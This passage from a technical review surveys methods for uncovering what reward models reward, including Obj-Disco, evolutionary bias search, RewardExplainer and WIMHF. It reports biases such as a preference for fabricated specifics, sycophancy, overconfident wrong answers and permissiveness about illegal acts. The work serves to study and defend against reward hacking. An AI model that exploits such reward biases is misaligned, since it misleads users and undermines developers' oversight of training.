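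| 3 | Triple spaces between words | 0.41 | 0.03 |

The line of attributes began with a typo in one of the sampled answers. The reward model penalised the first two attributes, so a procedure that kept only attributes with a positive effect would have dropped them. They were probably kept because the judge rated them so low that they fell near the frontier. The drop from 0.91 to 0.41 may not mean much, since each round uses a different small batch of prompts.

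Obj-Disco only reads existing answers, and none of the sampled answers had triple spaces, so it would have had no example to describe. Wang and colleagues accept that some of the biases they report may never affect a trained model, because a policy may never write such text.

The wording of a discovered attribute can also be too narrow. On questions about invented events, the search found that the reward model gave higher rewards to responses with a short, uncited quotation from a named official. This was one instance of a wider preference for fabricated detail. The researchers then wrote a broader attribute by hand, which called for specific but false details about the event. Adding such details raised the reward by 2.52 points on average, but the judge preferred the result only 16% of the time.

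To find out whether repeated mutation helps, Wang and colleagues compared three searches that each tested 320 attributes. One ran for five rounds with four variations per attribute, another ran three rounds with eight, and the last tested all 320 in a single round. The five-round search did best and the single round did worst, judging by the strength and variety of the biases found. But they ran each search only once, and only six topics produced any validated biases, so they say firm conclusions would need more runs. In a separate test with planted biases, the proposer did poorly when almost none of the sampled answers had the planted trait, which may explain the result.

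This method requires the reward model's score for any text the analyst chooses, but not access to the model's internals. Most of the cost comes from the judge.

### Training a model to explain comparisons

The evolutionary search produces information about which explanations are good and bad, but discards it when the search finishes. He et al. use that information to train RewardExplainer, a model that reads a prompt and two scored responses and explains why one scored higher. Each explanation consists of a few "mechanisms", short descriptions of behaviour such as "Restates the original equation before solving it."

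In the first stage of training, GPT-4o writes mechanisms for 4,825 pairs of responses, and a smaller model learns to imitate them. The smaller model can then write plausible explanations, but whether they are true of the reward model is still untested.

The next stage tests them. For each of 4,000 pairs, the explainer proposes several mechanisms, and another language model makes two edits for each:

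- ADD: it introduces the behaviour into the lower-scoring response. The reward should rise.
- REMOVE: it takes the behaviour out of the higher-scoring response. The reward should fall.

A mechanism passes only if both changes go in the predicted direction. He and colleagues then use direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of better and worse outputs without a separate reward model. For each pair of responses, the better output is the set of mechanisms that passed, and the worse output is an equal number that failed.

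Requiring both tests partly protects against side effects of the rewriting. If editing a response always improves its prose a little, ADD will succeed too often, but REMOVE will fail more often. If editing always makes the prose clumsier, the reverse happens. But the rule sets no minimum size for the change in reward. If a behaviour had no effect and each edit moved the reward up or down at random, the mechanism would still pass both tests about a quarter of the time.

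One of the paper's examples shows that an edit can change more than the mechanism being tested. The prompt is "Why can cattle fly?", and the proposed mechanism is answering directly before giving context. The lower-scoring response was a muddled paragraph about cattle and their wings. Adding a first sentence that cattle cannot fly raised its reward from 0.30 to 3.03, but that sentence also made the response more accurate, which could account for much of the increase. The REMOVE edit, which moved the correct answer from the beginning of the higher-scoring response to the end, is better evidence. It lowered the reward from 7.06 to 5.75.

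He and colleagues evaluated the explainer on 300 new pairs for each of three reward models. They also measured prediction accuracy by giving a judge one mechanism and the two responses in random order. The judge had to choose the response that fitted the mechanism better, and was correct if that response had the higher reward. With a 4-billion-parameter explainer, the results were:

| Reward model | Passed both tests: imitation only | Passed both tests: after DPO | Prediction accuracy: imitation only | Prediction accuracy: after DPO |
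|---|---|---|---|---|
| FsfairX-LLaMA3 | 32% | 48% | 74% | 92% |
| Skywork-V2-Qwen3-1.7B | 27% | 41% | 61% | 86% |
| RM-Mistral-7B | 38% | 43% | 78% | 87% |

GPT-4o, which had supplied the original explanations, passed both tests 35 to 38% of the time. So feedback from the reward model made a small explainer better than both GPT-4o and a method that uses predefined attributes.

For the first reward model, 92% of the mechanisms identified the higher-scoring response, but only 48% passed both tests. Some of the failures may be due to poor edits, but accuracy in picking the winner is not enough to confirm an explanation, because a description can fit the winning response without being the reason it won.

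Because an explanation of one pair does not describe the whole reward model, He and colleagues took mechanisms from 100 new pairs scored by RM-Mistral-7B, grouped similar ones and had language models summarise the groups. This produced a list of 15 general preferences, including step-by-step procedures, friendly conversational framing and explicit statements of confidence.

The list has no weights, and some of its entries conflict. For example, it includes both a preference for plain answers with little digression and a preference for answers that add background and wider implications. Both may hold on different prompts, but the list can't be used to predict which will be stronger when a user asks a simple factual question. He and colleagues also used discovered biases to retrain the reward models, which separately tests whether the descriptions are useful.

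Like the evolutionary search, RewardExplainer needs only scores for submitted text. Each reward model needs its own explainer. Training one of the smaller versions takes about three and a half hours on one high-end processor, not counting the edits. After that, explaining a new pair takes a single pass through the model.

### Learning features before naming them

All the methods above begin by having a language model propose descriptions, so they can find only the objectives it proposes. In *What's In My Human Feedback?* (WIMHF), Movva and colleagues instead start by finding numerical patterns in how responses differ, then use a language model to interpret them. Their method explains people's choices in preference data, but an analyst could apply the same steps to a reward model's choices.

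The method first turns each response into an embedding, a list of 1,536 numbers that represents the text's meaning. Subtracting one response's embedding from the other's gives a vector x that represents how the two responses differ. No single number in x has a clear meaning, so the method passes x through a sparse autoencoder.

An autoencoder is a neural network that converts its input into another form and then tries to reconstruct the input from it. In a sparse autoencoder, most entries in the intermediate form must be zero. Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, give the equations for a common version:

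z = TopK(W_enc(x − b))
x̂ = W_dec z + b.

The matrix W_enc converts the input into a list of feature values, and TopK sets all but the K largest to zero. The matrix W_dec turns the remaining values into a reconstruction, x̂, and b is an offset. Training adjusts the matrices and the offset to minimize the squared distance between x and x̂.

Each column of W_dec is a direction in embedding space, so the reconstruction is a weighted sum of a few directions. This resembles matching pursuit, except that a sparse autoencoder learns its directions from the data instead of starting with a given set. If a small number of directions must account for thousands of differences, each one has to capture a recurring pattern, and people can often recognise such patterns.

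WIMHF uses 32 features, most of which are zero for any one pair of responses. A feature can be negative, and its sign shows which response has more of the quality. For example, if response A uses emojis and response B refuses the request, the emoji feature might be 2.1 and the refusal feature −1.4, with the other 30 at zero.

In the second step, GPT-5 reads five pairs with large values of a feature and describes what distinguishes the responses. It does this five times, with different pairs each time. A smaller model then applies each description to 300 other pairs, marking which response fits it better. The correlation between these marks and the feature's values is the description's fidelity. WIMHF keeps the description with the highest fidelity and discards the feature if the correlation is not statistically significant.

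On average, 19.6 of the 32 features passed. When Movva and colleagues replaced the autoencoder with principal component analysis, a standard way of finding the main directions of variation, only 4.9 passed. The average fidelity with the autoencoder was 0.33, so many of the names are loose summaries. Movva and colleagues recommend reading examples with a range of values before relying on a name.

The third step relates each feature to people's choices:

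P(A beats B) = σ(α + βz + γℓ),

where z is now the value of one feature and ℓ is the difference in length. A positive β means that people tend to choose the response with more of the feature when length is the same. This is a correlation, and Movva and colleagues say that they cannot be sure the features cause the choices.

WIMHF's first two steps do not use the choices, so they can reveal what a dataset is able to measure before anyone votes. For example, contributors to PRISM and to Community Alignment received the same instruction, to start conversations about values. PRISM's responses came from 21 language models and differ mainly in style and in whether they engage with a sensitive question. Community Alignment's responses came from one model, prompted to give four responses with diverse values, and they differ more in content, such as whether they discuss social justice. A reward model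 can therefore learn little from votes on PRISM about the differences that are common in Community Alignment.

Movva and colleagues used a separate autoencoder to analyse each of seven datasets: LMArena, Community Alignment, HH-RLHF, PRISM, Reddit comments, PKU-SafeRLHF and the mixture used for the open model Tulu 3. To compare preferences across five of them, they chose 12 of the discovered features as, in effect, a fixed rubric, and had a judge apply it to 10,000 pairs from each of the five.

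Some preferences conflicted directly across datasets. Flippant jokes raised a response's chance of winning on Reddit and LMArena but lowered it in HH-RLHF. Reddit users favoured a critical stance that emphasised negative consequences, while Community Alignment annotators disliked it. Developers often combine such datasets to train one reward model, which receives contradictory signals about the same behaviour.

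A correlation can also suggest the wrong preference. In Community Alignment, emphasising sustainability lowered a response's chance of winning by 34 percentage points, although 75% of the annotators described themselves as centrist or left-leaning. When Movva and colleagues read the examples, they found that sustainability was usually irrelevant to the request. The annotators were probably rejecting the digression, but a reward model trained on their choices might learn to penalise the subject even when a user asks about it.

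The features achieved 84% of the full embeddings' improvement over chance, but only 67% of a full reward model's. This implies that the embeddings achieved only about 80% of the reward model's improvement, so more than half of the loss occurs before the autoencoder is involved. For example, embeddings are unlikely to encode whether an answer is correct. Movva and colleagues therefore removed mathematics, coding and other questions with objective answers, so the method is poorly suited to finding out how much a reward depends on correctness.

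In an earlier version of the paper, Movva and colleagues compared the top ten features from WIMHF and from Inverse Constitutional AI on each of five datasets. With length held constant, 43 of WIMHF's 50 features significantly predicted people's choices, compared with 28 of Inverse Constitutional AI's 50. Inverse Constitutional AI missed the preference for unsafe answers on LMArena and produced more general principles, such as answering with specifics. When both sets of features went into the same regressions, 34 of WIMHF's and 21 of Inverse Constitutional AI's remained significant, so each method found something the other missed.

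This comparison partly favours WIMHF because it ranks its features by the size of β, a criterion close to the one used in the test. WIMHF also predicts from the numerical features, not their names. The feature descriptions have an average fidelity of only 0.33, so they may omit some of what makes a feature predictive.

A sparse autoencoder can also be part of the reward model. Zhang and colleagues train one on a language model's middle-layer activations, the numbers the network computes as it reads a text. They remove the later layers and define the reward as a weighted sum of the autoencoder's features, so the formula r = C(r₁, …, r_k) holds exactly.

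However, this method explains a new reward model, not an existing one, and the builder needs full access to the network. The number of features is 16 times the width of the network, or about 65,000 for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, and 192 are active for each response. The sum is exact but hard for a person to read, and a language model still has to name the features. One feature responds to material as varied as chemistry calculations and advice on reusable code.

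### Differences in evidence and access

Of the methods in the table below, only Obj-Disco calculates a residual. ARGO comes closest, because a rubric that omits an important criterion will usually agree less often with the reward model. The evolutionary search and RewardExplainer test each candidate separately, and WIMHF estimates each feature's effect while holding only length constant.

The effects estimated for separate features cannot simply be added, because features can overlap. On LMArena, avoiding sexual content lowers a response's chance of winning by 14 points and refusing lowers it by 31, but a response that refuses a sexual request does both and does not necessarily lose the sum. Movva and colleagues found that the effect of avoiding sexual content remained after they controlled for refusals. A complete account of the reward would require the same check for every set of overlapping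 features.

| Method | What it explains | Source of candidates | Residual? | Access required | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obj-Disco | A reward, on the answers of a policy in training | Language model reads response trajectories | Yes | Reward scores and checkpoints | Weighted phrases with example trajectories |
| ARGO | A reward model's preferences between responses | Trained rubric writer | No, but it fits the whole rubric at once | Reward scores for response pairs | One rubric per domain |
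| Evolutionary search | Qualities the reward model favours and a judge does not | Language model reads scored answers, then mutates its suggestions | No | Reward scores for any text | List of biases with two measures each |
| RewardExplainer | Why one response scored higher than another | Trained explainer | No | Reward scores for any text | A few mechanisms per pair, which can be grouped into a general list |
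| WIMHF | Choices in preference data | Sparse autoencoder, with names added later | No | Response pairs and the choices between them | Named features with effects on the chance of winning |

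## What do these methods assume, and what happens when an assumption fails?

Obj-Disco treats the reward as a weighted sum of separate qualities. It also assumes that these qualities increase steadily during training, that a language model can notice and name them, and that a judge can score them. The other discovery methods share some of these assumptions. When an assumption fails, the search usually still returns a plausible list of qualities that fits reasonably well, so the failure can be hard to see.

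### Rewards that are not sums

Suppose a reward model favours confidence in a correct answer and penalises it in a wrong one:

| | Confident | Hedged |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 3 | 2 |
| Wrong answer | 0 | 1 |

If all four kinds of answer are equally common, the best weighted sum gives correctness a weight of 2 and confidence a weight of 0, because confidence adds a point as often as it subtracts one. This sum explains 80% of the variance in reward. An analyst would conclude that the reward ignores confidence, although confidence changes the score of every answer.

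The inferred weights also depend on how hard the prompts are. If the policy gets 80% of answers right and is equally confident in right and wrong ones, the weight on confidence is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. If it gets only 20% right, the weight is −0.6. A policy trained on the weighted sum inferred from the easier prompts would learn to sound confident even when wrong, which the original reward penalises.

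There are two ways to repair the fit. An analyst can add a term for the product of correctness and confidence, or use a formula that captures such interactions automatically. Alternatively, the list can include a better objective, "matches confidence to correctness", which scores 1 for confident correct answers and hedged wrong ones, and 0 otherwise. The reward is then exactly

2 × correctness + matching.

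Whether a reward is additive depends partly on which objectives are on the list. An interaction between objectives can be listed as an objective of its own, but the proposer would have to identify it, and if it involves correctness, the judge would have to be able to tell which answers are right. Chen and colleagues compared linear and more flexible formulas only on an artificial reward built as a weighted sum, so the same comparison on a public reward model would be more informative.

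### Biases that a linear correction can remove

Fein and colleagues treat "confident only when correct" as the ideal for a reward model. To measure how closely five reward models met it, they attached a label of low, medium or high confidence to answers and recorded which label each model preferred. They then correlated this preference with whether the model had ranked the correct answer first. The correlations ranged from 0.00 to 0.35, so none of the models came close to the ideal.

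Much of the problem was a general preference for answers that sound sure. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, one of the strongest models compared a plain correct answer with the same answer introduced by "I'm not entirely sure". It preferred the plain version 99.7% of the time on questions where it could pick out the correct answer, and 98.6% of the time where it couldn't.

To remove this preference, Fein and colleagues averaged the reward model's final-layer activations over hedged answers and subtracted the average over plain ones. This gives a direction p, scaled to length 1. They then replaced each activation vector h with

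h − α(p · h)p,

where α sets the strength of the correction. Reward models commonly compute the score as a weighted sum of these activations. In that case, the correction subtracts a multiple of a single number, p · h, from the reward. A bias that disappears under this correction behaves much like one additive term.

After the correction, the same reward model preferred the plain version 65.4% of the time on questions it could answer and 33.7% of the time on those it couldn't. The correction removed a general preference that had hidden how the model's choice depended on whether it could answer the question.

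The method also reduced the effect of length. One model picked a correct solution over a wrong one 81% of the time when the correct solution was concise, but only 56% of the time when it was padded. The correction raised the rate for padded solutions to 76% and left the rate for concise ones almost unchanged. It reduced biases towards answers in particular positions too, though not for every model.

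Sycophancy was harder to remove. On BigBench, a collection of varied reasoning tasks, a wrong suggestion from the user misled one model on 36.5% of the questions it could otherwise answer. Removing the direction for agreement cut this to 16.0%. However, it also cut how often a correct suggestion helped on questions the model couldn't answer alone, from 57.0% to 16.8%. A model should agree only when the suggestion is true, but a fixed deduction penalizes agreement either way, so it lowers both figures.

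Fein and colleagues therefore class length, uncertainty and position as low-complexity biases, and sycophancy and sensitivity to writing style as high-complexity ones. They present these classes as describing which biases respond to a simple correction, not how the network represents them. The classification also has exceptions. When they removed the directions for the confidence labels at full strength, the correlation with correctness rose from 0.18 to 0.39 for one model but fell from 0.35 to 0.13 for another. In the second model, those directions must have carried useful information as well as bias.

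### Objectives that move together

A weighted sum is easiest to interpret when its objectives can change separately. Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, examine what happens when they can't. They suppose that a reward combines several concepts, such as honesty and safety, and write c_i(x, y) for a score of how strongly a response expresses concept i. The best policy π* then satisfies

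log π*(y | x) = log π₀(y | x) + (1/β) Σ_i log c_i(x, y) + K(x),

where π₀ is the starting model and K(x) depends only on the prompt. Each concept has its own term, so subtracting that term should remove one behaviour and leave the rest alone. As they point out, this assumes that the concepts are statistically independent.

The researchers tested the assumption on five kinds of formatting: bold text, tables, emojis, em dashes and horizontal lines. Training Llama-3.1-8B on Dolci, a public preference dataset, made its answers more heavily formatted. They tried to prevent the increase in one kind at a time, for example by filtering the training data or by subtracting a score for that kind from the reward. They then counted all five kinds in the model's answers.

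Every family of methods also changed kinds of formatting it did not target. Many of the detectors seem to have responded to heavy formatting in general. Detectors built from sparse autoencoder features had smaller side effects but also reduced formatting less overall.

The same difficulty arises when discovery methods estimate weights. If two objectives have a correlation of 0.9, the margin of error on the difference between their weights is more than four times the margin on their sum. For example, an analyst may be able to show that bold text and tables together raise the reward, but not which one matters.

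Bhalla and colleagues suggest treating concepts as a hierarchy, in which formatting contains features such as tables and bold text. For a discovered list, that could mean reporting one weight for formatting and splitting it only when the responses vary those features separately. Counterfactual pairs can supply such responses, for instance by adding bold text to an answer without adding a table. Some traits are less entangled. Bhalla and colleagues made a model steadily more playful by increasing the reward for playfulness, though its general abilities declined somewhat.

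### Steady change over training

A reward can depend heavily on a quality that never increases from one checkpoint to the next.

Suppose a reward model deducts two points for insults, but the starting model never insults anyone. Every checkpoint gets a perfect score for avoiding insults, so the proposer has no change to describe and there is no variation to estimate a weight from. The discovered reward will omit the insult penalty. If a developer uses that reward to train another policy, only the KL penalty will discourage insults. Scoring a few insulting answers with the original reward model would reveal the missing objective.

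A quality can also rise and then fall during training. A policy might at first refuse more requests, both harmful and harmless, then learn that refusing harmless ones loses reward. Its average refusal scores at five checkpoints could be 0.3, 0.5, 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3. Someone comparing only the first and last checkpoints would see no change. "More refusals" would still pass Obj-Disco's loose trend test, but its weight could be close to zero, since refusals raise the reward on some prompts and lower it on others. As in the confidence example, a more precise objective would help, such as "refuse only harmful requests", which might increase throughout.

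Behaviours that appear on few prompts are even harder to discover. Bhalla and colleagues grouped the prompts in Dolci by content and found that many groups made up only about 0.1% of the data. Obj-Disco draws 100 prompts in each round, so the chance of drawing at least one prompt from such a group is about 10% in one round and 39% over five. Even if a behaviour went from never appearing on those prompts to always appearing, its average score over all prompts would rise by only 0.001. The proposer also has to suggest objectives that fit every trajectory in its batch, which makes it less likely to suggest a behaviour that appears in only one.

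An average over a whole dataset can hide a preference that appears only on certain prompts. One remedy is to search within groups of prompts. For each group, Bhalla and colleagues measured how the preferred responses differed from the rejected ones, then compared that with the difference in the rest of the data. They found that the Dolci dataset favoured sycophantic answers to speculative physics questions. Training on Dolci made the model more sycophantic on such questions, but its score on general tests of sycophancy changed only slightly.

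The researchers used the data to predict how training would change the model's answers, then compared those predictions with the actual changes. Predictions tied to particular kinds of prompt were less reliable (R² = 0.58) than predictions about features of responses in general (R² = 0.9).

Behaviours of the second kind were also hard to remove. Bhalla and colleagues tried to suppress four of them: sycophancy about physics, questionable fan fiction, recognising which benchmark a question came from, and inventing links to sensitive resources. The best intervention reduced all four on average, but the reduction was statistically reliable only for the links. Training still increased the questionable fan fiction somewhat after they filtered out examples of it. They suggest that related examples elsewhere in the data also encouraged it.

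### What the proposer can see and name

A proposer that reads existing answers can describe only the behaviours those answers contain. Sampling more answers can reveal uncommon behaviours, but not ones the policy never produces. Finding those requires a method that writes its own test cases, such as Wang and colleagues' evolutionary search.

Obj-Disco limits each objective to ten words, which is enough for one like "express confidence only when the answer is correct" (eight words). The limit is more restrictive for patterns that have no ordinary name.

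Fein and colleagues found one such pattern, which they call model-style sensitivity. They took 4,800 responses written by 24 language models and calculated the probability that each of ten other models assigned to each response. For each of the ten, they measured how far its probability exceeded the median of the other nine, and correlated this difference with the reward. A positive correlation for Qwen, for example, means that the reward model tends to give higher scores to text more typical of Qwen than of the other models.

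The correlations were weak on average, at 0.08 to 0.12 in absolute value, but every reward model had some between 0.2 and 0.4. The researchers roughly calculated that these larger correlations correspond to 4 to 16% of the variation in how the reward model ranks responses. A proposer is unlikely to suggest "sounds slightly more like Qwen than like its competitors", and a judge would have trouble scoring it. An analyst could instead add the number directly to the regression, along with others that need no judge, such as word count.

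### What the judge measures

An objective's weight is meaningful to a reader only if the judge interprets the objective's wording as the reader would. Obj-Disco relies on its panel of language models to check this.

The panel is not fully independent of the judge. Chen and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini as the judge and also put it on the panel with GPT-4.1-nano. If GPT-4o-mini gives the same score in both roles, the judge's score differs from the panel's average by half as much as it differs from GPT-4.1-nano's score. The threshold of 0.15 therefore allows the two models to differ by 0.30 on average, or about three points out of ten. A panel that excluded the judge would be a stricter test at no greater cost.

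Even a judge that understands the phrase will make mistakes. Unlike random mistakes, those that correlate with the reward can make an irrelevant objective look important. Suppose a reward depends only on length, and accuracy is unrelated to length. The judge, however, is impressed by long answers, so its accuracy score is

true accuracy + 0.5 × length,

with accuracy and length both standardised. The judge's score for accuracy then explains 20% of the variance in the reward, even though the reward ignores accuracy.

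Adding length to the regression would reduce the weight on accuracy to zero, but the analyst has to know which bias to control for. A second judge from a different company may help if it doesn't share the bias. Language models often train on similar text and human preferences, and reward models learn from human preferences too, so a judge and a reward model could easily favour the same superficial qualities.

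### Working without the reward

All of these methods assume the analyst can obtain reward scores, or at least the choices behind them. Outsiders can rarely obtain these, or the checkpoints, for a commercial model. They can collect the model's answers and try to infer the reward from those, as in inverse reinforcement learning, but the answers may fit many different rewards.

When Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell introduced algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning in 2000, they pointed out that many different rewards can fit the same behaviour. For example, a reward that is zero everywhere makes every policy optimal, so it is consistent with any behaviour. Joar Skalse and colleagues later worked out which changes to a reward leave various kinds of evidence about it the same.

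The ideal policy from RLHF gives more information than a single best action would, because it assigns a probability to every response. If the analyst knows these probabilities for both the starting model and the trained policy, rearranging the formula for the ideal policy gives

r(x, y) = β log(π*(y | x) / π₀(y | x)) + a constant for each prompt.

Suppose the starting model chose each of two responses equally often, and the trained policy chooses the first 73% of the time. This fits both a reward difference of 1 with β = 1 and a difference of 0.1 with β = 0.1. Without the starting model, the analyst cannot even tell whether the first response had a higher reward, because the preference may have existed before training. If the policy almost never writes a certain kind of response, samples from it contain very little information about the reward for such responses.

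The formula also assumes that training succeeded. Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann showed in 2018 that behaviour alone cannot separate what an agent wants from how well it pursues it. An agent that perfectly maximises a reward behaves exactly like one that perfectly minimises the negative of that reward. The two explanations are about equally simple, so preferring the simpler one doesn't solve the problem. An analyst must assume something about the agent's rationality. For language models, an analyst can reasonably assume that training raised the reward, but not that every new behaviour contributed to the increase.

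An early application to language models had the same difficulty. *Insights from the Inverse* (Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues, 2024) trained two small models, with 70 million and 410 million parameters, to avoid toxic text, then looked for a reward that scored the trained model's non-toxic outputs above the starting model's toxic ones. The recovered rewards classified sentences as toxic or non-toxic with 84% and 89% accuracy.

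This showed that some information about a reward can be recovered from outputs. But the researchers already knew the objective was toxicity and chose their examples accordingly, so the method couldn't have revealed an unexpected objective. The recovered reward was also a weighted sum of the network's activations rather than a readable list of qualities.

The procedure produced 60 versions of the reward for the smaller model, one after each pass through the training process. Joselowitz and colleagues compared eight that classified toxicity about equally well. Some heavily penalized toxic sentences, while others gave large rewards to harmless ones. The researchers consider this variety useful because a developer can choose the version that suits the task. But it is a limitation for anyone trying to identify the original reward, because the classification results give no reason to prefer one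 version over another.

### Differences between runs

Even with the reward and the checkpoints, results vary from run to run. Chen and colleagues published four runs of Obj-Disco on the helpfulness reward from their case study:

| Run | Discovered objective | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Enhance specificity and clarity in practical advice | 0.35 |
| | Increase response length and verbosity | 0.27 |
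| | Increase permissiveness in discussing illegal or unethical acts | 0.08 |
| 2 | Increase informativeness and detail | 0.71 |
| | Increase provision of explicit personal or sensitive details | 0.11 |
| 3 | Increase informativeness and depth of detail | 0.33 |
| | Amplify biased and prejudiced language | 0.10 |
| | Reduce explicit endorsement of illegal or harmful activities | 0.03 |
| 4 | Increase specificity and detail | 0.78 |
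| | Maximise repetition and verbosity in refusals or disclaimers | 0.03 |
| | Enhance ethical and safety-related content filtering | 0.00 |

Some form of specificity or detail has the largest weight in all four lists, and also in all four lists from the version that uses only the first and last checkpoints. This is good evidence that more detailed answers earned more reward on these prompts. The size of the effect is less certain, since the weight ranges from 0.33 to 0.78. Part of that variation may come from the wording, because each phrase has its own scoring guide, and in the first run part of the effect may have been attributed to length.

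The runs differ on harmful content. The first suggests that the reward favours being more permissive about illegal acts, while the third suggests that it favours endorsing them less. Both could be true, because a policy can discuss crime more freely while endorsing it less. But a developer who saw only the first list would probably conclude that the reward weakens the model's safeguards, and one who saw only the third might conclude the opposite. Both weights are small, and the published lists have no margins of error.

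A single run is therefore best treated as a source of hypotheses. Each objective it lists deserves a direct test, and it may have missed others that matter. If a run has a 25% chance of finding a given objective, an analyst needs 11 independent runs for a 95% chance of finding it at least once.

After several runs, the analyst can combine the candidate objectives, remove any that duplicate another's meaning, and have one judge score them all on the same responses with the same scoring guides. This turns the discovered objectives into a fixed rubric and puts every run's results on the same scale. The conflict between the first and third runs would become two separate measurements, one for discussing illegal acts and one for endorsing them. Repeating the fit on different samples of prompts would then show how much each weight varies.

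## Do discovery methods find objectives that fixed rubrics miss?

Two studies directly compare discovery methods with fixed lists. Chen and colleagues counted how often Obj-Disco and several simpler methods reported a harmful objective in the same reward. He and colleagues compared open-ended explanations of individual scores with explanations chosen from a fixed list.

### The 34-trial study

Chen and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter policy with a public reward model for helpfulness, which was built on GPT-2 Large, a small language model from 2019. The prompts came from the harmlessness part of HH-RLHF, where people often try to get an assistant to say something harmful. A reward for helpfulness may favour answering requests that a model should refuse, so there was good reason to expect a harmful objective.

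They ran each method 34 times. After each run, a judge read the discovered phrases and flagged any misaligned objective, meaning one that clearly promotes something like illegal activity, misinformation or sycophancy. A run counted as a success if the judge flagged at least one phrase.

The comparison methods find their objectives in different ways:

- Zero-Shot gives the proposer trajectories from 25 prompts and asks once for the full list of objectives. Limited-Zero-Shot does the same with three prompts, to imitate an analyst with few resources.
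- Iter-Filter collects many candidates from 25 random prompts, picks among them at random, and keeps those that pass Obj-Disco's tests for interpretability and trend. It does not check which candidate fits the reward best.
- Fixed-15 and Fixed-3 select objectives by fit, as Obj-Disco does, but have no proposer. Each run draws 15 or 3 objectives at random from a list of 20 and selects from those.
- The random-sampling version is Obj-Disco with one change. The proposer reads answers to randomly chosen prompts instead of the prompts with the largest residuals.

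| Method | Runs with a flagged objective | Rate | p-value for the difference from Obj-Disco |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obj-Disco | 20 of 34 | 58.8% | – |
| Fixed-15 | 15 | 44.1% | 0.33 |
| Random sampling | 11 | 32.4% | 0.051 |
| Fixed-3 | 8 | 23.5% | 0.006 |
| Iter-Filter | 7 | 20.6% | 0.003 |
| Limited-Zero-Shot | 2 | 5.9% | below 0.001 |
| Zero-Shot | 0 | 0% | below 0.001 |

Obj-Disco clearly did better than the last four methods. Those differences would remain significant after correcting for six comparisons, which lowers the threshold from 0.05 to 0.0083.

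In most of the published runs, the harmful objectives had much smaller weights than detail did, so Zero-Shot, which has one chance to name the main changes, tends to name detail or clarity and miss the harmful objectives. Obj-Disco considers up to 18 candidates in each round, so some of its advantage may come from having more to choose from.

The comparison with Fixed-15 is inconclusive. Obj-Disco succeeded in five more runs, a difference of about 15 percentage points, but the 95% confidence interval ranges from about 9 points in favour of the fixed list to 38 points in favour of Obj-Disco. Chen and colleagues would have needed roughly 180 runs of each method to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 15 points.

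The random-sampling version tests whether it helps to show the proposer the prompts with the largest residuals. The difference is larger, at 26 points, but its p-value is just above the usual significance threshold. Chen and colleagues suggest that residual sampling helps the method find objectives that are less correlated with each other.

With random sampling, open-ended search succeeded in 11 runs, compared with 15 for Fixed-15. That difference could easily be due to chance, but it gives no sign that open-ended search is better by itself. If Obj-Disco has an advantage over a fixed list, it probably comes from directing the proposer to the answers that the current explanation predicts worst.

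### Where the fixed list came from

Chen and colleagues write in the main text that Fixed-15 relies on a "manually-curated objective set", but the process in their appendix is largely automatic. A proposer read trajectories from three prompts at a time and suggested two objectives per batch. The procedure dropped those that failed the interpretability and trend tests, and continued until it had 20. Chen and colleagues say this imitates what a developer might do now.

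Other researchers also call such lists "static". *DRACO* (2026), which trains AI agents on long tasks, built its static rubric from 720 attempts by the untrained policy. GPT-5.4 proposed criteria for each task, and the researchers reduced them to 21 and froze the list before training.

Fixed-15 is therefore a discovery method whose candidates stay the same from run to run. Its results don't show how well a rubric would do if people wrote it before seeing any of the policy's answers. That rubric might do worse because its writers would know nothing about this policy, or better because a safety team would almost certainly list help with illegal acts as a candidate.

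The judge's instructions are close to such a rubric. They list seven kinds of misalignment, including weaker safeguards, discrimination and manipulation, and tell the judge to flag only objectives that clearly belong to one of them. A strange objective outside these categories would not have counted, so the study measures how often a method finds a foreseeable harm without being told to look for it.

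Fixed-3's low rate is also hard to interpret because in many runs its random draw may have included no harmful objectives. The published results include at least three harmful objectives from the list of 20, such as "Amplify normalization of controversial or offensive content". If there were exactly three, a random draw of 3 would include at least one of them only 40% of the time, compared with 99% for a draw of 15.

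### Flags and misses

The judge was given only the wording of each objective, so the success rates count objectives that sound harmful, whether or not the reward favours them. Chen and colleagues read samples from the final checkpoint to confirm that the behaviours Obj-Disco named were present. This check is useful, but a behaviour can be present even if the reward did not encourage it. Estimating each method's false-alarm rate would require running every method on a reward known not to favour harm.

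The judge may also have missed some harmful objectives, because its instructions classify greater detail as benign. One run with random sampling found "Increase factual specificity about poisons", with a weight of 0.23, and Chen and colleagues do not count it as misaligned. The p-value for the benefit of residual sampling is 0.051, so reclassifying one or two runs could change whether the benefit counts as significant.

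Even with a perfect judge, a single run of Obj-Disco would not be a reliable safety check, because it found no misaligned objective in 41% of runs. If runs are independent, the chance that three runs all miss is 0.41³, or about 7%. The confidence interval for the success rate is 42% to 75%, so that chance could be from about 1.5% to 19%.

These figures are for finding any misaligned objective, and finding a particular one is harder. No harmful objective appears twice in the four published runs compared in the previous section. All 34 runs analysed the same reward model, so the success rate could be quite different for another.

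### Open-ended explanations compared with predefined attributes

He and colleagues compared the two approaches on 300 response pairs for each of three reward models. For each pair, GPT-4o either wrote three explanations or chose three attributes from the predefined list that Jiang and colleagues used. As before, an explanation had to pass the addition and removal tests.

They also tested three smaller models that write open-ended explanations, before and after training on feedback from the reward model. The table shows the share of explanations that passed both tests, with ranges covering the three smaller models:

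| Reward model | GPT-4o, predefined attributes | GPT-4o, open-ended | Small explainers before feedback | Small explainers after feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FsfairX-LLaMA3 | 21% | 36% | 32–33% | 44–48% |
| Skywork-V2-Qwen3-1.7B | 23% | 35% | 25–28% | 38–41% |
| RM-Mistral-7B | 19% | 38% | 36–40% | 43–45% |

The first two columns isolate the effect of open-endedness fairly well, because GPT-4o supplies the explanations in both. Letting it write its own explanations instead of using predefined attributes raised the pass rate by 12 to 19 percentage points. The last two columns show the effect of training on the reward model's feedback, which added 5 to 16 points. On FsfairX, open-endedness accounts for about 15 points and training for 12 to 16. Comparing the trained explainer with predefined attributes would combine the two effects.

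The results for RM-Mistral-7B were also stable. He and colleagues trained one of the explainers three times with different random seeds, and it outperformed predefined attributes by 25 or 26 points each time.

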